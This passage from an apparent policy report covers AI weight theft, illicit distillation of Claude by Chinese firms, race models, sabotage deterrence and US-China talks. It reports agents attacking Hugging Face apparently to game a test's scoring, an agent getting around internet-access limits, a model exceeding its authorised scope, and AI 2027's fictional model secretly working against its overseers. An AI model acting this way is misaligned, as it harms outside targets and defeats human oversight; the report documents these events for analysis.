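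The lack of known thefts is hard to interpret, because an intelligence service would hide a successful theft, and the victim might not notice it or might prefer not to announce it. Chinese AI companies have used thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, which would make little sense if they already had its weights. This is some evidence that those companies had no stolen copy of the models they were querying, but it shows much less about what a foreign intelligence service might hold.

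### What a thief would still lack

A thief still needs hardware to run the model, so Chinese developers' shortage of compute would limit what they could do with stolen weights, though how much depends on their goal. A thief with 1 percent of the hardware assumed in Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million automated researchers could still run 200,000, many more than any AI company employs today. These copies would soon run short of chips for their experiments, so the thief's research would probably gain far less than one would expect from 200,000 researchers. A hacking campaign needs fewer copies and no experiments, so a lack of compute would do little to prevent one.

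Stealing the weights also would not give a thief the training data, the code that produced the model, or the record of failed attempts that experienced staff use to know what to avoid. The thief could use and adapt the model but might not be able to build its successor. This is a serious obstacle with today's models, but it would be a smaller one if the stolen model could do AI research at expert level, because the thief could use it to work out the missing steps.

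A stolen copy of the weights also lacks any improvements the developer makes after the theft. Suppose a rival four months behind catches up by stealing the developer's best model. If both then progress at the same pace, the developer never regains its lead. But if automated research makes the developer twice as fast as the thief, after four months it will again be ahead by four months of progress at the thief's pace. To keep up, the thief would have to steal the newer model too, or learn to use the stolen one for research as well as the developer does.

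### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can get some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. In distillation, it sends a strong "teacher" model many requests and trains its own "student" model on the answers. Developers legitimately distill their own models, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns that copy a model's abilities without permission, usually through fake accounts.

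Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of such campaigns in September 2026 and gave figures for five of them. The last column below shows Anthropic's totals divided by the length of each period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
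| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two developers were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to sell access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations.

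The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text gives the student model a method to imitate as well as a result. Claude normally returns only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba made Claude write the reasoning out in full and turned the transcripts into training data for three versions of its Qwen models.

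The totals don't show how much of this material went into training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Those exchanges count towards the totals, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of them. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning that it had already collected.

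Alibaba also used Claude to develop its systems for training models and to help with research on their design. This differs from distillation because Alibaba was using a competitor's model to do research, which it could do without the weights as long as its accounts stayed open.

### How much distillation explains

People disagree about how much of the progress of Chinese AI companies comes from distillation. Anthropic argues that it gives them advanced abilities with a fraction of the time, compute and money. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation significantly improved abilities such as coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and they bring a real improvement. Alibaba's total is 15,000 times that number. When Anthropic banned its first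 pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, which suggests that it valued the answers.

However, the experiments show what transcripts can add to a model, not what they did add to Qwen. A company can use millions of transcripts only if it already has a strong base model, enough compute and engineers who know how to train it, so two companies with the same transcripts could get very different results. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's identification of who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its rivals' success as copying. Training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without Claude's answers, could settle much of the dispute, but only the accused companies can do this.

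Distillation probably helped these companies, perhaps a great deal in coding and reasoning, but Anthropic's figures don't show how far behind they would have been without it.

Distillation usually produces a weaker copy than theft would, because the student model learns only from the answers it is trained on. Distillation can still spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain skills relevant to biology or hacking even when the transcripts contain little about either subject, and the teacher's safeguards do not carry over.

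Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans whole networks of accounts and can ask users to prove their identity. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that Claude writes between steps of a task. In tests, student models trained on transcripts with these defences improved clearly less at coding and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust". It says Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. One developer's defences may therefore mainly lead copiers to target other developers' models.

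### What an unreleased model may be worth

A rival can distil only a model it can query. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. If a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders have to steal the weights or gain access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had such a model in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as stronger than the released ones. Anthropic said the model was one of many exploratory versions it trained without intending to release.

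Events in December 2026 suggest that a spy inside a leading AI company might learn of undisclosed weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-making and code-breaking agency, urged the operators of sensitive government networks to move immediately to stronger encryption. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption systems now in use, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

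The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". But a joint statement by the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, as CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Gupta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. In the Wall Street Journal's account, however, an official declined to name the companies, and it was unclear what they had found or how significant it was. The official said only that the warning did not concern a theoretical result that Anthropic had published two days earlier. It is also not public whether an unreleased model made the discovery.

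Even so, such a discovery would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted messages they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt them later. A new method of attack could let them read some of those messages. Someone who stole the model might also use it to find further weaknesses before anyone had fixed them.

A thief might need only what the model has discovered, such as a code-breaking method, which could be described in a one-megabyte document. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model to 93 days, but the document could be sent in eight seconds. A company whose AI makes important discoveries therefore has to guard them as well as the weights, and a traffic limit won't protect the discoveries. Stronger encryption will protect new messages from such a method once organisations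 have installed it, but not messages that a foreign agency copied years ago and kept.

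## Why developers and states race

Strict security, longer tests, closer supervision of AI agents and later releases all slow a developer down. A developer that fears being overtaken may skip any of these precautions.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this fear into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, however careful the losers were.

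When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 on average and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. In return it accepts an extra 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which costs 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut pays, so both teams make it, and then another. They stop when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

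s = µ/(2e) = 0.5

The winner now has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Yet neither team can do better by being careful alone.

Lower enmity makes the teams much more cautious. With *e* = 0.5, the same formula gives *s* = 1, and both teams take every precaution. Adding teams makes each one less cautious. With *n* teams the formula becomes *s* = µ/(*en*), so five hostile teams would settle at *s* = 0.2. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so its own recklessness seldom harms it.

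The result also depends on what the teams know about each other. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 over a hostile rival, it runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks to compensate.

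The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races with µ = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about capability. Adding competitors can reduce the risk. With µ = 5, *e* = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

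Nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages show only the direction of each factor's effect. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have vague information about one another, dislike some rivals more than others and be unsure how safe they were. The model also has a single finish line, while AI companies release new models every few months and can recover from falling behind.

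The model also has no one outside the race who can stop it. *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion to add a government regulator. It also raises a more basic objection, that developers need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all. For example, an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Where safety and usefulness coincide, a careful company may also be a fast one, and the model's trade-off between safety and speed disappears.

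### Why a small lead matters more once AI does the research

In most industries a company can stay six months behind the leader for years and still make money. Automated research could make the same six-month gap a much bigger disadvantage. In the earlier worked example, with returns to research above 1, software quality doubled nine times in about 17 months after full automation. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. When the leader automates its research, its software is about 2.5 times as good as the rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, the rival is still six months behind but has completed little more than three doublings, and the leader's software is about 50 times as good.

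If returns to research were below 1, the ratio would shrink and a late start would matter less over time. But a developer that can't rule out the explosive case has a reason to hurry now, and knows that its competitors do too. In the race model's terms, the prospect of automation raises *e*, because losing might be permanent.

Compute could widen the gap further. Transformer reported in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026) that OpenAI planned to run its automated research intern on about eight times as much effective compute as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has in total. Transformer concluded that a temporary compute advantage could become permanent if this led to self-improving AI.

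Governments may be willing to take greater risks than companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind an enemy. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, before which the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

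### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that fear of sabotage could restrain the race. A government has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The threatened government will therefore want to disable the project before it is finished.

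If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could respond first with espionage, then with hidden sabotage of training runs, then with open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally with missile strikes and wider hostilities. The state could do little to stop them. A deep underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state can expect to finish a bid for dominance, so none has much to gain from starting one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already exists.

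"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects two better-known alternatives to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that the other side had stopped. It says a secret American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be visible to satellites and would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. To keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to work to keep nuclear deterrence stable, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

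One weakness of deterrence is that it depends on detecting a rival's progress, which is difficult. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot detect a better algorithm running inside it. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could estimate the company's acceleration only roughly, and a foreign intelligence service would have much worse access. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI companies are easy to spy on, and the poor security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic support this view. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their weights and research much better, which would deprive spies of the information that deterrence depends on. Inspections could provide that information only if governments agreed to them.

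It is also unclear what would justify an attack, because research becomes automated gradually, whereas the use of a nuclear weapon is obvious. A government that waited until AI did all the research might act too late, but if it acted earlier, it would be attacking ordinary commercial research. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

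The most serious objection is the danger of escalation. Under nuclear deterrence, a government that receives a doubtful warning can usually wait, because it will still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM it has to strike before the rival succeeds, so a false alarm could start the conflict. Training runs also fail by accident, so a developer might blame a foreign power for its own software fault, or mistake sabotage for a fault and learn nothing from it. Hendrycks and colleagues value hidden sabotage partly because it causes little diplomatic damage, but sabotage can't deter a rival that doesn't notice it. Their argument is convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do, though it gives much less reason to expect the result to be stable.

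### How far behind China is

Most American arguments for racing are about China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on.

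Other estimates make the gap look smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The lag could still be months, because two models can get similar scores on a test that has become easy for both. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding. But British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. That finding is also narrow, since CAISI, the American tester, based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

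The best current estimate is therefore that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months in general ability. The lag may have shortened recently. Epoch AI reports that the best models with published weights, from any country, have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, and Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models. The true gap could still be larger if American developers have better models that they haven't released.

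The gap in hardware is much wider. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. It also expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in foreign data centres. In one case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

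Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's head, blames a chip shortage for holding China back. In remarks to investors that leaked in July, he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, or 8 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 this year for all its AI customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now. His numbers fit the outside estimates, though he may have preferred to blame suppliers when explaining a lag to investors.

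China has so few chips that it ought to be further behind the United States than it is. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone would put it about 13 months behind, and attributes much of the difference between that and the actual gap to distillation. If so, American developers unwillingly help determine how fast their Chinese competitors advance.

American companies also have much closer competitors at home. Epoch AI's data show that Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. All three scored well above the DeepSeek model released in the same weeks. An American company that paused alone for two months would be more likely to lose its place to an American rival than to a Chinese one.

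### Pauses and calls to slow down

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This closely fits the race model, in which the leader takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows when everyone knows everyone's capability.

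The events of the following summer fit it less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI recognised only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

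OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters soon reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

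Companies in a race can evidently stop some of their work without waiting for everyone else. The race model doesn't allow for this because its teams face the consequences of a disaster only once, at the end, whereas OpenAI had to answer for an accident during the race. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted after something had gone wrong, and neither left the race. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic finished training new models that summer and autumn.

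On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

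The two promises concern oversight, and a company can keep them without slowing down. Coordinating on pace would be a bigger sacrifice, and no company can achieve it alone. Their willingness to endorse it is still some evidence that they feel trapped, because competitors who each wanted to race would have no reason to ask for a joint limit. Trapped competitors would gain from one, just as both teams in the two-team example would gain from a binding agreement. But a company might also support a limit because it expects to be ahead when the limit takes effect.

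President Trump rejected the idea. Axios reported that by 14 September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", though he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology at a summit in China in November, but added that "we have to be careful".

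Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went further than Amodei. She wanted Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was reacting to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now runs AI at Meta. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people would keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path", but didn't say that Meta would stop.

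### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers while they compete. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' argument that such talks would also teach Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. China publicly called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important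 pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and creating a direct line for warnings of serious incidents. None of these aims would limit how fast either country automates its research.

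After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA found no written statement from the talks that contains this agreement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

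In early December 2026, the dialogue consisted of stated aims and one unwritten understanding, and public reports did not make clear whether a formal session had taken place. Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

An incident line could still be useful, since a government that learns quickly that a rival's AI has escaped control is less likely to mistake the result for an attack. The race model gives a reason for caution about sharing more than news of incidents, because rivals who learn that they are nearly level may take more risks. But intelligence services will estimate each other's progress anyway, so the model's safest case, in which rivals don't know how far along the others are, is not realistic. Lower enmity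 reduces the risk in almost every version of the model, and talks may help with that even if they settle little else.

### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

Some doubt that the race with China is as close or as inevitable as its loudest promoters suggest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, said China was "nanoseconds behind" while arguing that Nvidia should sell China more chips. Their interests don't make them wrong about how close China is, but people who believed that every month mattered would presumably want China to have fewer chips.

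China's conduct is also hard to reconcile with an all-out race. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its best chips, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the country's own chip industry. Bessent confirmed in November that few had been ordered, according to AsiaOne. A government determined to win in the next year or two would probably have bought every chip on offer. Beijing may instead be preparing for a longer contest, or may not share the American belief that a short lead could become permanent.

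If so, talk of a race could help create one. An American government that assumes China will never slow down has no reason to slow down, and China can then use American haste to justify its own. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related argument against an American superintelligence project, which they expect would provoke hostile countermeasures.

Those who want to keep going reply that somebody worse would take the lead. They fear an authoritarian government would be the first to control the most powerful technology in history. Transformer adds that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and tend to publish their weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives this some support, because its safeguards did not stop it from helping the government testers with hacking. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents have also attacked outsiders, so the difference is one of degree.

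How much of its lead the United States would lose in a pause depends on how long the pause lasts and who joins it. If every American developer stopped for six months and China kept its present pace, a lead of seven months would shrink to one. After a year's pause, China would be five months ahead. But China would struggle to keep its present pace if the United States also cut off its supply of American chips and stopped it from copying American models. If the estimate of a 13-month lag on compute alone is roughly right, these measures could eventually extend the American lead by several months. They would also make China more hostile, and in the race model greater enmity makes both sides take more risks.

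## How the four risks affect one another

Many attempts to reduce one of the four risks also affect the others. For example, cutting off China's supply of American chips could lengthen the American lead, but it would also give China a stronger reason to steal American models. The table lists the main links between the risks. The first seven add to the danger, and the last three reduce it.

| Link | Effect | Evidence so far |
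|---|---|---|
| Automation → concentrated power | Longer leads, fewer staff who could object | Research has sped up at Anthropic, but no company has a lasting lead |
| Automation → theft | Stolen weights bring a research workforce | Follows from how models work; no confirmed theft from a leading company |
| Theft → racing | The leader has less time for safety | Untested; depends on the thief's compute |
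| Racing → theft | Developers put off slow, costly security | Indirect: two leading companies are at or just below SL3 |
| Theft → concentrated power | Secrecy weakens outside checks | Anthropic already withholds some evidence |
| Concentrated power → racing | Rivals turn to sabotage | Theory only |
| Racing → concentrated power | Governments merge rival projects | Proposals only |
| Theft and diffusion → less concentrated power | More people have comparable models | Open models trail closed ones by about four months |
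| Competition → less concentrated power | Customers and governments have alternatives | Holds while companies are close |
| Secure lead → less racing | The leader can afford to be careful | Theory, and weak support from company policies |

### How one risk adds to another

Automation can widen leads because the first company to automate then improves fastest. Chan and colleagues add that a state could turn a modest lead in military research, for instance in hacking, into a decisive one. Automation also reduces the number of people whose cooperation a company's leaders need. A handful of people is easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a large department, and a government could more easily take over a company that didn't depend on its staff. There is little evidence for these effects because AI has not obviously replaced researchers yet.

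Automation is more clearly linked to theft. A model that makes research 1.5 times as fast lets its owner do a year's work in eight months. A thief with enough compute would get the same benefit, so every advance in automation makes the weights more attractive to steal. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba covertly used Claude to help with its research, competitors already want this kind of help.

Theft in turn reduces the time available for safety work. A developer six months ahead can spend up to that long on tests and repairs before a rival overtakes it. If the rival steals the newest model, that lead may disappear immediately. A developer may also rush if it suspects a theft, even mistakenly.

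A developer racing to stay ahead has good reason to keep its weights from competitors, but isolating its systems slows its research immediately, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Competition therefore favours protections that take little of researchers' time, such as monitoring, over those that slow them down. The security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since a fast-growing company may have weak security for many other reasons.

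Fear of theft can also justify secrecy. Arnold has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he argues that public disclosure can't stop spies. He wants the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, and to vet the people who work on them. Such rules would keep out journalists and independent researchers as well as spies, and an employee might have to reveal secrets to report misconduct. However, Anthropic showed METR the evidence it withheld from the public, so a company can keep secrets and still let outsiders check its work.

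A rival that can't catch up may try sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect in their theory of deterrence. Sabotage might not be difficult. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese parts, many of which an attacker could compromise. According to Arnold, Gladstone also describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. These claims are hard to check, partly because the public version of the report omits some text. Sabotage would probably lead to more secrecy, and perhaps to retaliation.

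Racing can also concentrate power directly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It cites a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI. Such a programme might speed up US development and make the country's models harder to steal, but it would end the competition that now limits the power of any one American developer. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements, so this link remains speculative.

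### Links that reduce the danger

The leader loses its exclusive access to the best AI if someone steals a copy of its model or a competitor builds an equally good one. Chan and colleagues think the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and that better AI could make the world more stable in fields where defenders have the advantage. But if an intelligence service steals a model, only a second government gains access, and courts, newspapers and opposition parties still have nothing comparable. Publishing the weights gives far more people access, including criminals.

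Competition limits a company's power because governments and customers can go elsewhere, but it also pushes companies to race. If three companies are a few weeks apart in their progress, they can't easily dominate one another, but any that pauses for long will fall behind.

A secure lead gives the leader time to be careful. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this when all competitors know one another's capabilities. But the lead also makes the leader more powerful and gives its rivals a reason to attack, and the leader may choose to use the time to get even further ahead. There may be no length of lead that keeps both racing and concentrated power low.

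### How much a theft would change

Suppose, as an original illustration and not a published estimate, that a leading developer does research at ten times today's pace and a rival is six months behind. The rival could then be up to 60 months, or five years, of today's progress behind. The gap would be that large only if the leader had worked at the tenfold pace for the whole six months. In the earlier worked example, where research accelerates gradually, a six-month lag at the ninth doubling comes to only about two years.

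If the rival steals the leader's newest model and the software around it, the gap closes at once. But if the rival has one-sixteenth of the leader's compute, roughly China's share relative to the United States, it can run only one-sixteenth as many automated researchers. In the growth model of Chan and colleagues, progress depends on research labour to the power λ, so with equal software the rival's research is slower by a factor of 16^λ.

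| λ | Thief's research is slower by a factor of | Thief's pace, compared with today | Time until the leader is five years of today's progress ahead again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| 1 | 16 | 0.6 times | 6.4 months |
| 1.4 | 49 | 0.2 times | 6.1 months |

The theft erases the leader's head start, but the leader regains it in six to eight months. Even if the leader stopped improving its models for three months after the theft, a thief with λ at 1 would get ahead by less than two months of progress at today's rate. The leader could make that up in about six days. With λ at 0.5, the leader would need a month to catch up.

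These results assume that the leader's pace stays at ten times today's, that both sides devote the same share of their chips to research, and that the thief can use the stolen software as well as its maker does. A thief with only the weights would do worse, while one that could steal each new model as it appeared would do much better.

The thief could also have much more than one-sixteenth of the leader's compute, because that ratio compares whole countries and several companies share the American total. If China gave all its chips to one project and the leading American company had a quarter of American chips, the thief would have a quarter of the leader's compute. At λ = 1, its research would then be a quarter as fast as the leader's, rather than one-sixteenth as fast.

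The result would also change if software were close to its physical limits when the model was stolen, because the leader would then have little room to pull ahead again, however much compute it had. A thief who wanted the model for hacking would not need to keep up in research.

### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which theft, racing and concentrated power trigger one another. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and one of its five authors is a former OpenAI researcher. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

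In early 2026, OpenBrain's best model makes the company's work on algorithms 50 percent faster. Its executives realise that China would now gain nearly the same benefit by stealing the weights, whereas a year earlier they had worried mainly about leaked trade secrets. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, so its government begins to pool researchers and chips in one project led by DeepCent. Chinese leaders expect to get away with stealing the weights only once, and debate whether to do it immediately or wait for a better model.

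AI 2027 describes a scenario in which OpenBrain, an American company, has a model in January 2027 that triples the pace of its work on algorithms. The company keeps the model from the public. Chinese spies, who had held off until then, steal it in February. The American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centre. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

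The theft also changes OpenBrain. Military and intelligence staff join its security team, and everyone who works on its models soon needs a clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. British government testers learn nothing about the newest models, because OpenBrain promised to share models only before their public release.

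By August, DeepCent has adapted the stolen model but works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against them and ask the company to stop using it. The argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4, and the story splits into two endings.

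In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue, and the model secretly designs a successor to serve its own aims. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes for caution and OpenBrain builds a more transparent model. The new model speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for the old one, and OpenBrain's lead begins to shrink. To protect that lead, the president effectively shuts down the projects of five other American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

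Some of the people now in charge consider seizing power, but none of them tries, partly because a hidden loyalty would be easier to detect in the more transparent model. By December DeepCent's models are about as capable as OpenBrain's, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. China fears that America will build an insurmountable lead and considers going to war. In this ending, trying to avoid loss of control therefore concentrates power and brings the two countries closer to conflict.

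### How the predictions have fared

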